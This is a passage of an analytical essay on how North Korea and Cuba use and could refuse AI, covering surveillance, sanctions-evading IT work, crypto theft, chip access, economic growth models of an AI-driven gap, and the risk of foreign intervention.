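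The regime also points cameras at its own security services, apparently to make it harder for them to take bribes. The Star's *North Korea is buying Chinese surveillance cameras* (2024) quotes Williams and Slavney as writing that "unlike humans, security cameras cannot be bribed". This is the closest North Korea has come to what the third answer predicts, a ruler using machines to control subordinates. But as long as a person watches the footage and decides what to report, an officer can bribe that person instead.

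### Income from theft and remote work

North Korea also uses computers to earn foreign currency. Several thousand of its IT workers hold jobs with foreign companies under false identities. They hand over nearly 90 percent of their pay, which brings the regime hundreds of millions of euros a year, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts*. That total is plausible, since 3,000 workers earning 100,000 euros a year each would hand over about 270 million at that rate.

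Cryptocurrency theft brings in more. An international team that monitors sanctions estimated the thefts at about $2 billion in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). In October 2026 thieves took $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft so far, which Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) links to North Korea. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's total for 2026 at $7.4 billion. That is about 22 percent of North Korea's national income and about 1.5 times the $5 billion it may earn from Russia this year.

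The regime can't spend all of that, because exchanges can freeze stolen coins and launderers take a share. The income is also very uneven. By TRM Labs' figures, North Korea stole $5.4 billion in the nine years before 2026, an average of $0.6 billion a year, and the Binance theft alone exceeded the nine-year total. A ruler can't plan a budget around such thefts, but the income doesn't depend on a patron's goodwill.

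To get this money, the regime has to give some of its best-educated people the internet access it denies everyone else. It accepts the risk for a few thousand people whom it can supervise and whose families mostly remain in North Korea.

AI has made the remote work easier. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that appeared to belong to a North Korean job scheme. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described workers who could not write basic code or professional English without its Claude models but still got and kept jobs at large US companies. The regime had previously needed years to train each worker. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one worker who attracted interest from about 20 companies in a day.

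### Kim Jong-un's plans for AI

North Korean scientists have published on neural networks since the 1990s, at first for tasks such as forecasting air pollution, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). The government founded an AI research institute in 2013, and many universities have started AI programmes since 2018. In one 2022 study, researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards, to train a program to fight simulated battles. They rewarded the program for winning, for landing a larger share of its shells on the enemy and for surviving longer. The study suggests an interest in small artillery battles, but it does not show that the army uses such a program.

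North Korea's AI research effort is small. Its scientists published 161 AI papers between 2017 and 2023, compared with about 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States, according to Daum News' *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*, which summarises a second 38 North survey. North Korea published about a hundredth as many papers per person as China. The count excludes secret military work, which may account for much of the effort.

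Kim Jong-un has repeatedly promoted military AI since early 2025. In March of that year he said unmanned aircraft and AI should be a top priority in modernising the armed forces (GZERO Media). In September he watched a test of attack drones and called for rapid development of AI, and some weeks later he promised to make AI and unmanned systems a central pillar of the military (The Korea Daily, *Not just nukes*). In February 2026 he claimed that a new rocket launcher used AI (Institute for the Study of War, 2026).

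The party congress that month made this official policy. It was the first congress to call for AI in the armed forces, and it told every service to use AI to modernise its forces and battle plans. Kim's plans also included attack systems that use AI and weapons that can hit enemy satellites (Malay Mail, 2026). In late October he attended a display of attack drones and called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026).

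All these statements come from state media, and a ruler who wants to deter enemies has reason to exaggerate. But North Korea has gained experience and equipment that would help it act on them. RUSI, a British defence institute, reports that North Korean troops in the war against Ukraine learned to move in small teams and direct artillery with drones, and that Russia has helped modernise North Korea's arms factories. The Institute for the Study of War judges in a third update (2026) that Kim is probably changing the army's structure and training to match what the troops saw.

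Kim's interest in drones therefore comes largely from watching what other armies do. Selection pressure is acting here through fear of rivals, which counts against the third answer's claim that rivals hardly matter.

### Cuba's late and expensive internet

The Cuban government did not let ordinary citizens hold a mobile phone contract until 2008. It opened public Wi-Fi hotspots in 2015, and in December 2018 the state telephone company, ETECSA, began selling mobile data. The smallest monthly package, 600 megabytes, cost about $7, nearly a quarter of the average state wage.

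Before they had mobile data, Cubans made substitutes for it. Sellers carried the *paquete semanal* ("weekly package"), about a terabyte of foreign films, television and apps, from house to house on hard drives. They mostly left out politics, and the government tolerated them. Gamers in Havana also built SNET, a network of cables and antennas that reached tens of thousands of users without connecting to the internet. In 2019 the government banned private networks of this kind and moved SNET's users to state computer clubs. SNET brought in far less foreign material than the paquete, but it let strangers talk to each other on equipment the state did not own. The government also bans unlicensed satellite internet terminals.

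High prices are harder to interpret. In May 2025 ETECSA limited cheap data to about six gigabytes a month and charged 3,360 pesos, over half the average monthly wage, for three more gigabytes. Students at the University of Havana organised a class boycott in protest. Expensive data keeps poor people offline, which may suit the government. But ETECSA said it needed foreign currency to maintain the network, and it sold packages to emigrants who paid in dollars for relatives on the island. A company short of dollars would probably have done much the same without any political motive.

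Deliberate shutdowns are also hard to tell from breakdowns. The government cut off mobile internet during the protests of July 2021, and a month later it made spreading false news online an offence. *Cuban Internet Blackouts Spark Outrage Amid Rising Protests and Social Unrest* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that people in Centro Habana and Regla lost mobile data on 19 June 2026 as new protests began, and that many called it deliberate. But power cuts also stop phone masts. *Cubans Outraged at ETECSA After Widespread Blackout Disrupts Mobile Service* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that when the grid collapsed on 6 July, ETECSA admitted that backup generators had failed too. If one district lost data while voice calls still worked there, that would be better evidence of censorship than a general loss of signal.

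The government does not stop every picture of a protest from getting out. An activist posted images of the crowd in Palma Soriano on Facebook on 1 December, according to Navarro.

### Cuba's AI strategy

Cuba's government says it wants AI, and has said so more often as the economy has worsened. Its 2024 strategy covers areas including ethics, training and public administration (OECD, *Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Cuba*, 2026). When officials presented it, Díaz-Canel said that Cuba should aspire to be "at the forefront", at least in Latin America and the Caribbean (OnCubaNews, *Government affirms it is working to "advance in the incorporation"*). At the 2025 Havana trade fair, the government announced a consortium of 22 universities, state bodies and companies to build a "sovereign" AI (CiberCuba, *The Cuban regime aims to develop a "sovereign" artificial intelligence*,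 2025). In May 2026 Díaz-Canel told academics to speed up the creation of a Cuban AI (CiberCuba, *Díaz-Canel calls for the acceleration of the creation of a Cuban AI*, 2026).

In June the government went further and announced that foreigners could invest in ETECSA's data centres and that private firms could sell cloud computing. It kept restrictions on infrastructure it considers critical to national security, according to CiberCuba's *Cuba opens ETECSA's data centers to foreign investment* (2026). The plan follows the pattern of Cuba's earlier economic concessions.

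Investors have little reason to come. Seven weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order expanding sanctions on Cuba (elTOQUE's *US Expands Sanctions on Those Sustaining Repression in Cuba* (2026)). The law firm Steptoe warns that GAESA, the military holding company, is involved in so many industries that foreign companies could face liability in almost any part of the economy.

Cuban officials blame the United States for the lack of hardware as well. In Prensa Latina's *US blockade on Cuba causes technological suffocation* (2026), a deputy minister of communications says the embargo denies Cuba powerful servers and AI chips. Independent experts cited by CiberCuba also blame central control, which has stifled competition and investment. Both are probably right, since the embargo keeps out American chips and the state telephone monopoly predates the AI boom by decades.

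Cuba's power cuts hold back AI in the economy much more than in the security services. A server with eight modern AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100 of them need around one megawatt, or about 0.03 percent of Cuba's peak demand. A diesel generator could supply this by burning roughly 40 barrels of fuel a day. The interior ministry could therefore run a useful AI system through a national blackout, while shops, clinics and factories without electricity could not use it.

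### Using AI and letting it decide

In almost all of its known uses of AI, North Korea treats it as a tool and leaves the decisions to people. An IT worker who has a chatbot draft an answer still chooses what to say, and a hacker who uses one to find mistakes in code still picks the target. The phone software that replaces words applies a rule an official wrote. Facial recognition at Pyongyang's airport may identify travellers, but as far as outsiders know, a guard decides what happens next.

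Drones are the most likely exception. A government that let an attack drone select its own target after launch would be delegating a decision to kill to AI, though only in a narrow military form. State media have described North Korean drones as using AI but have not made clear whether an operator has to approve each strike. 38 North judged some of the work on autonomous systems to be at an early stage.

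In QOSHE's *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), the political scientist Khang Vu warns that North Korea could give AI the power to launch nuclear weapons in case an attack killed the leadership. Vu offers no evidence that it has done so, but North Korea already lets field commanders launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. That delegation shows that a ruler who guards power closely may hand over even the gravest decision if otherwise nobody could make it.

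There is also no public evidence that Cuba has delegated decisions to AI in its economy, administration, army or police. Its strategy mentions using AI in public administration, which could mean anything from translating forms to deciding who gets a pension.

The lack of evidence that software makes official decisions about people is more informative for Cuba than for North Korea. Cubans post complaints about the state online every day, so somebody would probably notice if software began to refuse benefits or issue fines. North Korea could let software choose whom the police arrest without outsiders finding out for years.

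### Unwilling or unable

A government without AI may have refused it or failed to get it, and only refusal would support the case that rulers can turn AI down. One way to tell which is to see whether the government tries to get it, and North Korea tries hard. The Estonian service lists AI among the technologies that North Korean agents look for abroad. The director of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University said in 2025 that the institute was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries, and that UN sanctions were a serious obstacle (The Moscow Times (2025)). In January 2026 a single unnamed source in China told Daily NK that North Korean agencies were ordering the most advanced graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and smuggling them across the border.

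The AI chips North Korea has so far seem to be old. A South Korean state think tank, the Institute for National Security Strategy, identified three that it uses, all eight to ten years old: Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a phone processor. If the Daily NK source is right, powerful agencies may have better chips.

North Korea generates too little electricity for the giant data centres that train the most advanced models, but enough for smaller ones. Vu argues that the country also lacks the electricity for data centres, since it generated only 4.2 percent as much as South Korea in 2024. That works out to about 25 terawatt-hours, or an average of around 2,850 megawatts. A 10-megawatt centre with several hundred AI servers would use 0.35 percent of that, and the regime has always found electricity for projects it cares about.

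The distinction between training a model and running one has mattered more since companies began releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, and NK News' *How North Korea could leverage China's DeepSeek AI model* argued that the model gave Pyongyang a way to build its own. North Korean researchers were following the field closely. That February, state media showed study materials on GPT-4 at Kim Il Sung University (The Asia Business Daily's *"DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US," Says North Korea*). Chinese developers have since released much stronger open models.

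At half a byte per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters fits on one of the old chips, a P100 with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, or 32 P100s, and would run slowly on them. Four modern chips with 141 gigabytes each, which a smuggler could carry across a border in a suitcase, could hold the same model and run it much faster.

Money is not a serious obstacle either, at least for North Korea. A server with eight modern chips costs roughly $400,000. If smuggling doubled that price, 100 servers would cost $80 million, or 4 percent of the value of the cryptocurrency North Korea stole in 2025. Cuba would find that sum harder to raise while it is short of fuel and medicine, but it could run a smaller model on a few ordinary machines.

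Foreign companies also can't cut off access to an open model once it is on a computer in Pyongyang, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can ban North Korean accounts. The regime would still have to trust a model that foreigners trained. It would also have to retrain the model so that its answers to officials didn't include what the rest of the world writes about the Kim family, though retraining an existing model costs far less than building one.

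Inability is therefore becoming a weaker explanation for not using AI in police work, censorship and office work. It is still a good explanation for not using AI to run a whole economy or army, which would take far more computing hardware than either country could smuggle in or power.

### What the record supports

This record best fits the third answer, that autocrats will adopt AI for control. North Korea's regime has installed cameras that watch its own police, and it allows phones that record what their owners do. But the fit is only moderate, because the third answer predicts that AI will replace officers and officials. There is strong evidence that North Korea wants AI as a tool, but little that it wants AI to replace these people. It still employs informers, and Kim's push for drones owes at least as much to foreign armies as to fear of his own.

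North Korea and Cuba, the best-known examples in the case for refusal, do not show that a ruler can survive decades of refusing AI, because neither has refused it and useful AI has existed for only a few years. They do show that a ruler can refuse a valuable technology for a long time when it endangers the regime. North Korea has kept the open internet from its people for about three decades, which has hurt its science and trade. Kim might treat AI in the economy the same way if he came to see it as equally dangerous.

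The evidence from North Korea and Cuba does little to support or undermine the second answer, that an AI-driven gap would be different, because no such gap exists yet. But Kim's reaction to the war in Ukraine suggests that a visible military disadvantage moves him to act faster than poverty ever has.

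## How far an AI-driven gap could exceed past gaps

South Korea's income per person was about equal to the North's around 1970 and 28 times as high in 2025. The gap widened by an average of 6 percent a year if the two incomes were equal in 1968, or 7 percent if they were equal in 1976. North Korea's economy now grows by about 3.5 percent a year, so the leading economies would have to grow by about 10 percent a year to widen the gap at that pace again.

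North Korea's regime has already survived a gap that widened faster. Between 1990 and 1998 its economy shrank by about 4 percent a year while South Korea's grew by about 6 percent, so the gap between them widened by about 11 percent a year. The leading economies would have to grow by 15 percent a year to match that today.

The table starts from the present ratio and assumes that North Korea keeps growing at 3.5 percent.

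| Growth in leading economies | Gap after ten years | Time for the gap to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 25 to 1 | Never |
| 10% a year | 52 to 1 | 38 years |
| 15% a year | 80 to 1 | 22 years |
| 20% a year | 123 to 1 | 16 years |
| 30% a year | 274 to 1 | 10 years |

At comparable prices, the United States already produces roughly 80 times as much per person as Burundi, whose ruling party has been in power since 2005. But Burundi's neighbours are also poor, so it is a weak precedent for a regime with a rich rival across the border. No government today faces a gap close to 274 to 1.

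### Why AI could make growth much faster

An economy can turn its output into machines within a year or two, but a new worker takes about 20 years to raise and educate. If machines multiply while the workforce stays the same size, each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this limit. A company could spend its profits on chips and robots, copy the AI onto them and have more workers within months.

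Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out how fast such an economy might grow. They call growth explosive if world output in one year is at least 30 percent above its previous peak. One of their arguments relies on research. More AI workers produce more output and also more ideas, and both pay for still more AI workers. Growth keeps accelerating if

β + λ/φ > 1

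Here β measures how strongly output responds to more machines and AI workers, and λ/φ measures how strongly technology responds to more research. A US estimate of λ/φ is 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Just above that value, doubling the number of machines and AI workers would raise output by about 60 percent.

Their other main argument doesn't depend on new ideas. If an economy invests a share *s* of its output, it can grow by more than 30 percent a year as long as an AI system that does one person's work costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7). With a fifth of output invested, the limit is about $15,000. They also put the 2023 cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices and a guess at how much computing the human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, the cost rises to $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But the price of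 computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would bring $150,000 down to about $9,400 in a decade.

The calculation leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, each worker would cost $115,000 and the economy would have to invest 83 percent of its output, which no country could do. With robots at $10,000, it would have to invest 29 percent, a smaller share than China invests. Explosive growth therefore depends on cheap robots as well as capable software, unless most of the work can be done at a desk.

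Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned against putting much confidence in that estimate.

### Bottlenecks

Most economists expect far less, mainly because work consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

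Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measure these bottlenecks with σ (sigma), which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that these tasks account for a share *s* of the economy's costs. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, is perhaps a third of the economy. Making all of it free would raise output by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less than a fifth at the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. A 50 percent gain spread over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth, so the Korean gap would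 widen more slowly than it did in the past.

Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same mathematics but get a much larger increase in output. In one of their examples, AI automates 90 percent of tasks, σ is 0.5, and output rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold by Jones and Tonetti's formula. The results differ because the formula leaves the remaining tenth of tasks with the workers and equipment they already had, while Erdil and Besiroglu also move everyone whose work was automated into the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by ten again. The real increase is probably between the two, since some accountants could retrain as nurses but many could not.

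In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if machines keep improving as fast as they have in American business generally. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes explode before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, produces much faster growth even though it includes bottlenecks. In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. They then tried more cautious assumptions: investors doubt how far automation will go, developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, and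 displaced workers cannot change jobs. Growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

The model forecasts high growth partly because it assumes milder bottlenecks, with a default setting equivalent to a σ of about 0.6. It also assumes that software without robots can replace people in every task, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. Potlogea and Ho do not believe its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027, and they cannot fully explain why its recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, when actual investment was a small fraction of that. But they are right that critics can also call the model too conservative, because it leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing.

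Acemoglu (2024), the best-known sceptic, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 5 percent of tasks within ten years, and would save about 14 percent of costs on them. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over the decade. AI has improved a great deal since then, so 5 percent now looks too low. But even if AI took over half of all tasks, the same savings would raise productivity by only 7 percent. His result depends as much on the small savings as on the small share of tasks, and AI that replaced workers outright could save far more than 14 percent.

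*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, covers the whole range with three scenarios for the United States. It was published by an institute of the AI company Anthropic. In 2030, output is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. If South Korea gained as much and the North gained nothing, the ratio of 28 to 1 would become 29, 30 or 37 to 1. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The study leaves out advances in robotics and attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

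| Estimate | Main assumption | Growth | Pace of widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI does 5% of tasks within a decade | Under 0.1 points a year extra | None |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | Machines improve as in business generally | 2.5% by 2075 | None |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | All machines improve like computers | Nearly 10% by 2040 | Like the average since 1970 |
| *GATE*, cautious version | AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% | Above that average |
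| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI does almost half of cognitive work | 15% by 2030 | Like the 1990s |
| *GATE*, default version | AI can do 30% of tasks | Above 20% | Without precedent |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can do nearly all work | Above 30% | Without precedent |

The last column compares each growth rate with a North Korea growing at 3.5 percent. Only the estimates at the bottom of the table imply a larger gap than the regime has already survived. Those estimates hold only if AI takes over physical work or bottlenecks are milder than Jones and Tonetti think.

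Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14 percent chance to an exceptionally rapid advance in AI by 2030. They expected such an advance to raise growth substantially, though that need not mean 15 percent a year. An unprecedented widening of the gap is therefore possible in the next few years, but not the most likely outcome. It is much harder to rule out over several decades, because growth in the cautious models is limited by tasks that AI cannot do yet.

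### What the economy shows so far

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, US output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average since the Second World War. That rules out the default version of *GATE* as a forecast for these years, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027, so the economy of 2026 should look much the same in both.

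AI is already widening the Korean gap in another way, because South Korea makes memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge quantities. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's GNI per capita to exceed $40,000 for 1st time in 2026* that the country's national income in the second quarter was 26.4 percent higher than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation. If it grew at that pace all year and the North's income rose by 9 percent, as in 2025, the ratio would rise from 28 to 1 to about 32 to 1.

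South Korea's gain comes from selling to the AI industry rather than from replacing workers. Output grew by only 3.7 percent after inflation, while real income, which also counts what exports can buy abroad, grew by 15.6 percent. A fall in chip prices could reverse much of the gain.

### Would the gains reach a country that refused AI?

Countries that fell behind have usually caught up partly by copying, and new technologies now reach them sooner. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries (*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, 2010) and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The delay was well over a century for steamships and less than ten years for the internet.

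A technology can reach a country early without being widely used. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the delays before new technologies reached poor and rich countries had converged over two centuries. But poor countries used each technology less intensively once they had it, and this gap grew. Comin and Mestieri conclude that the growing gap in use explains most of the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century. North Korea's internet is an extreme case of low use.

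Open-weight AI models could reach a country almost at once, but the benefits would take longer because factories have to reorganise their work around a new system. In economic models of fast growth, AI does whole jobs rather than advising the people who do them. A ruler who let officials consult AI but required them to make every decision themselves would get only part of the gain.

Even a short delay becomes expensive if the leaders grow fast. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-making organisation, compares the leading economies to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch first. The riders behind are still only a few seconds late, but the distance to the leader grows because the leader is moving faster. A country that follows the same path as the leaders with a fixed delay would fall behind as follows:

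| Delay | Leaders grow 2% a year | Leaders grow 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 times as rich | 3.7 times as rich |
| 10 years | 1.2 times | 14 times |
| 20 years | 1.5 times | 190 times |

In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, late adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been with no delay. A country that refused AI outright would keep falling further behind, because its delay would keep growing.

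A country that refused to delegate decisions to AI would still get some of its benefits through cheaper imports. North Korea imported $2.66 billion worth of goods in 2025, according to NewsTomato's *지난해 북한 경제 3.5% 성장…1인당 국민소득 187.3만원* (2026). If AI halved the price of all these goods, the same money would buy twice as much, a gain worth about 8 percent of national income at the old prices. Cuba depends much more on imports and would gain more, if it could pay for them. A ruler can accept cheap solar panels and medicines without letting AI decide anything, so a country would lose less by refusing AI delegation than by cutting off trade.

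The leading countries might try to keep the gains for themselves. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if larger economies grow faster because they can reinvest more. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output, does not trade with the rest of the world, and each side grows at a rate proportional to its size. If the larger bloc initially grows 3.3 percent a year, its share reaches 71 percent after 20 years and 94 percent after 29.

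Forethought thinks this could happen, but only if a country or bloc with more than half of world output made a determined effort to stop others from copying it. Otherwise, the essay predicts a lot of copying. For instance, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German factories, which would put the new robots in Germany. Britain tried to prevent copying during the Industrial Revolution by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

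A commenter in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that spying and copying happen at human speed. If AI made technology advance much faster, stolen designs might be obsolete by the time anyone could use them. This objection is weaker for a rival that uses AI to copy, but it applies fully to a regime that has refused AI.

US policy currently favours selling AI abroad. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes technology exports as a way to establish American dominance. North Korea and Cuba would miss most of that trade because sanctions already cut them off from American technology. If Germany or Brazil copied American AI, North Korea and Cuba would not benefit directly, and more countries would be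 ahead of them.

### Why a larger gap should matter to a ruler

A ruler who has ignored a gap of 28 to 1 might also ignore one of 274 to 1. The risk to him would depend on whether his country grew more slowly than others (relative decline), became poorer than before (absolute decline), or kept its income but lost international influence.

A country can fall behind others without its ruler losing anything. If North Korea's economy grew by 3.5 percent a year, it would be 41 percent larger after ten years, even if other economies grew faster. Kim Jong-un would have more to spend on the army and the elite. His citizens would have more reason to envy foreigners but could still do little about it.

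The ruling circle is more likely to be a problem, because its members compare themselves with rich people abroad. Suppose 5,000 insiders now get gifts worth $20,000 a year each, and expect them to keep pace with foreign incomes that grow by 30 percent a year:

| | Cost of gifts | Share of North Korea's income |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $0.1 billion | 0.3% |
| After 10 years | $1.4 billion | 3% |
| After 20 years | $19 billion | 28% |

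The ruler could manage the first ten years easily, but not the second ten. The example probably exaggerates the danger, since AI would make many luxuries cheaper, and officials may care more about outranking each other than about matching a banker in Seoul. But the example still shows why a regime could seem unaffected by a growing gap for a long time and then quickly run into trouble.

Fast growth elsewhere could also make a country that refuses AI poorer in absolute terms. Erdil and Besiroglu list land and energy among the inputs that an AI-driven economy might run short of, and shortages would raise prices for everyone. UN sanctions allow North Korea to import 4 million barrels of crude oil a year, which costs about $360 million at $89 a barrel. At five times the price, it would cost $1.8 billion, two thirds of what the country now spends on all its imports. The regime could offset some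 of the increase by selling its coal and minerals at higher prices, and AI might lower energy prices by making solar panels and reactors cheaper to build.

Even when a country's economy has shrunk, its regime's risk of falling has usually risen only modestly. A ruler who expected his economy to keep growing, however slowly, as other countries used AI would have little reason to fear the gap just because it was large.

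### Surviving with less and less influence

Loss of influence is the most predictable effect. North Korea's national income was $33.8 billion in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund puts world output at about $117 trillion. The country therefore has about 0.03 percent of world output, or one dollar in every 3,500, with 0.3 percent of the world's people. If it kept growing by 3.5 percent a year, its share would change as follows:

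| World growth | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.030% | 0.032% |
| 15% a year | 0.010% | 0.004% |
| 30% a year | 0.003% | 0.0003% |

In the last case North Korea would produce one dollar in every 330,000. Growth of 30 percent a year would probably run into physical limits within 20 years, but a shorter period of such growth would still make the country's economy negligible.

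North Korea's share of world output is already nearly negligible. If the country stopped trading, few companies outside China and Russia would notice. Its share could fall by nine tenths without other governments treating it much differently, because they pay attention to its nuclear weapons and its position next to China and South Korea. Cuba has no nuclear weapons and has relied more on its doctors, diplomacy and reputation in poorer countries, so it has more influence to lose.

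A temporary lead could also become permanent. Once the leaders reached the limits of technology, their growth would slow, and even a country that had refused AI for decades could start to catch up by copying them. But Forethought points out that the leaders might by then have claimed resources that nobody owns today, especially in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that adopted AI later could use the same machines but would find those resources taken.

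Wei Dai's point that holdouts would survive but hardly matter to the long-run future is strongest here. That outcome would worry someone who cares about how humanity uses the solar system. But a ruler who wants to die in office and leave the country to his daughter can accept a tiny share of world output, as long as his weapons still deter richer states from removing him.

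## Whether foreign powers would leave a lagging regime in place

No army has invaded North Korea since the Korean War, or Cuba since exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Different things have protected the two regimes, and AI could weaken some of those protections more than others.

### Conquest since 1945

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines "state death" as a country's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently at some point. If there were around 65 states at a time, the average state's risk of dying was about 0.5 percent a year. That is a tenth of the average autocratic regime's risk of falling, so even then most autocrats faced more danger at home than from abroad.

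States between rival powers were much more likely to lose their independence. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves, and Japan annexed Korea after fighting China and Russia for influence there.

Since 1945, very few states have annexed another entirely. North Vietnam took South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to take Kuwait in 1990 but failed. Fazal attributes the decline in conquest mainly to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then enforced. Nuclear weapons made great powers more afraid of war, and trade gave them access to resources they might once have conquered.

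This norm protects borders much better than it protects rulers. The Soviet Union replaced Hungary's government in 1956 and Vietnam replaced Cambodia's after invading in 1978, but neither annexed the country. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, even though neither country's borders changed.

Secure borders have also helped some bad rulers stay in power. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that leaders of weak states no longer had to worry much about defending their territory. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire could focus on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army. He lasted 32 years, until rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda drove him out in 1997. The norm therefore reduces selection pressure between states, though a ruler who lets his army decay can still lose to a smaller enemy.

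The norm against conquest may not last. Fazal's *State Death* warned that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Fazal's *Conquests Are Back* (2025), written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, described the norm as crumbling. The political scientist Dan Altman doubts it was ever that strong. According to a Dickey Center notice of his new book (*Dan Altman*, 2026), large conquests have become rare, but states have kept seizing small pieces of territory.

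If the old risk of 0.5 percent a year returned, a revolutionary regime's total annual risk would rise from 1.1 to 1.6 percent, and its chance of lasting another 50 years would drop from 57 to about 45 percent. A backward state beside a powerful rival would probably do worse than this average.

### The cost of occupation and the fear of chaos

Military planners often assume that an occupier needs 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, which means about 520,000 for North Korea and 195,000 for Cuba. The whole active US Army has around 450,000. Bruce Bennett and Jennifer Lind estimated in 2011 that even after a peaceful North Korean collapse, it would take 260,000 to 400,000 troops to keep order and secure weapons.

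According to Fazal, occupiers have also rarely achieved their long-term political aims, and about half of the states that lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, often because the inhabitants resisted.

South Korea has another reason for caution, because it might have to support 26 million poor people. Raising the North's income per person to half the South's through transfers alone would cost about 635 trillion won a year at 2025 figures, nearly a quarter of South Korea's national income. West Germany spent perhaps 4 or 5 percent of its output on East Germany, which started out far less poor than North Korea and had a quarter of West Germany's population, while North Korea has half of South Korea's.

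The United States has a similar but milder worry about Cuba, because a collapse or an invasion could send many more emigrants across the Straits of Florida.

AI could lower these costs. An occupier with patrol robots and automated surveillance would need fewer soldiers, and if South Korea's economy were ten times its present size, the same 635 trillion won would be about 2 percent of its income. A wide gap would then make a lagging regime cheaper both to remove and to support. But robots would not make the inhabitants accept a foreign government, and North Koreans would probably expect more help from a richer South.

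### North Korea's deterrent

Artillery is the oldest part of North Korea's deterrent. Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, and half of South Korea's people live in or around it. A 2020 RAND study estimated that an hour of shelling aimed at the city could kill or injure about 130,000 people.

This threat worked before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. US commanders expected a war to kill or wound about 50,000 American and nearly half a million South Korean troops within three months, and the administration negotiated instead. Kim still values the artillery, and in May 2026 he ordered more long-range guns along the border, aimed at Seoul and the US headquarters in South Korea, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic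 Posture* (2026).

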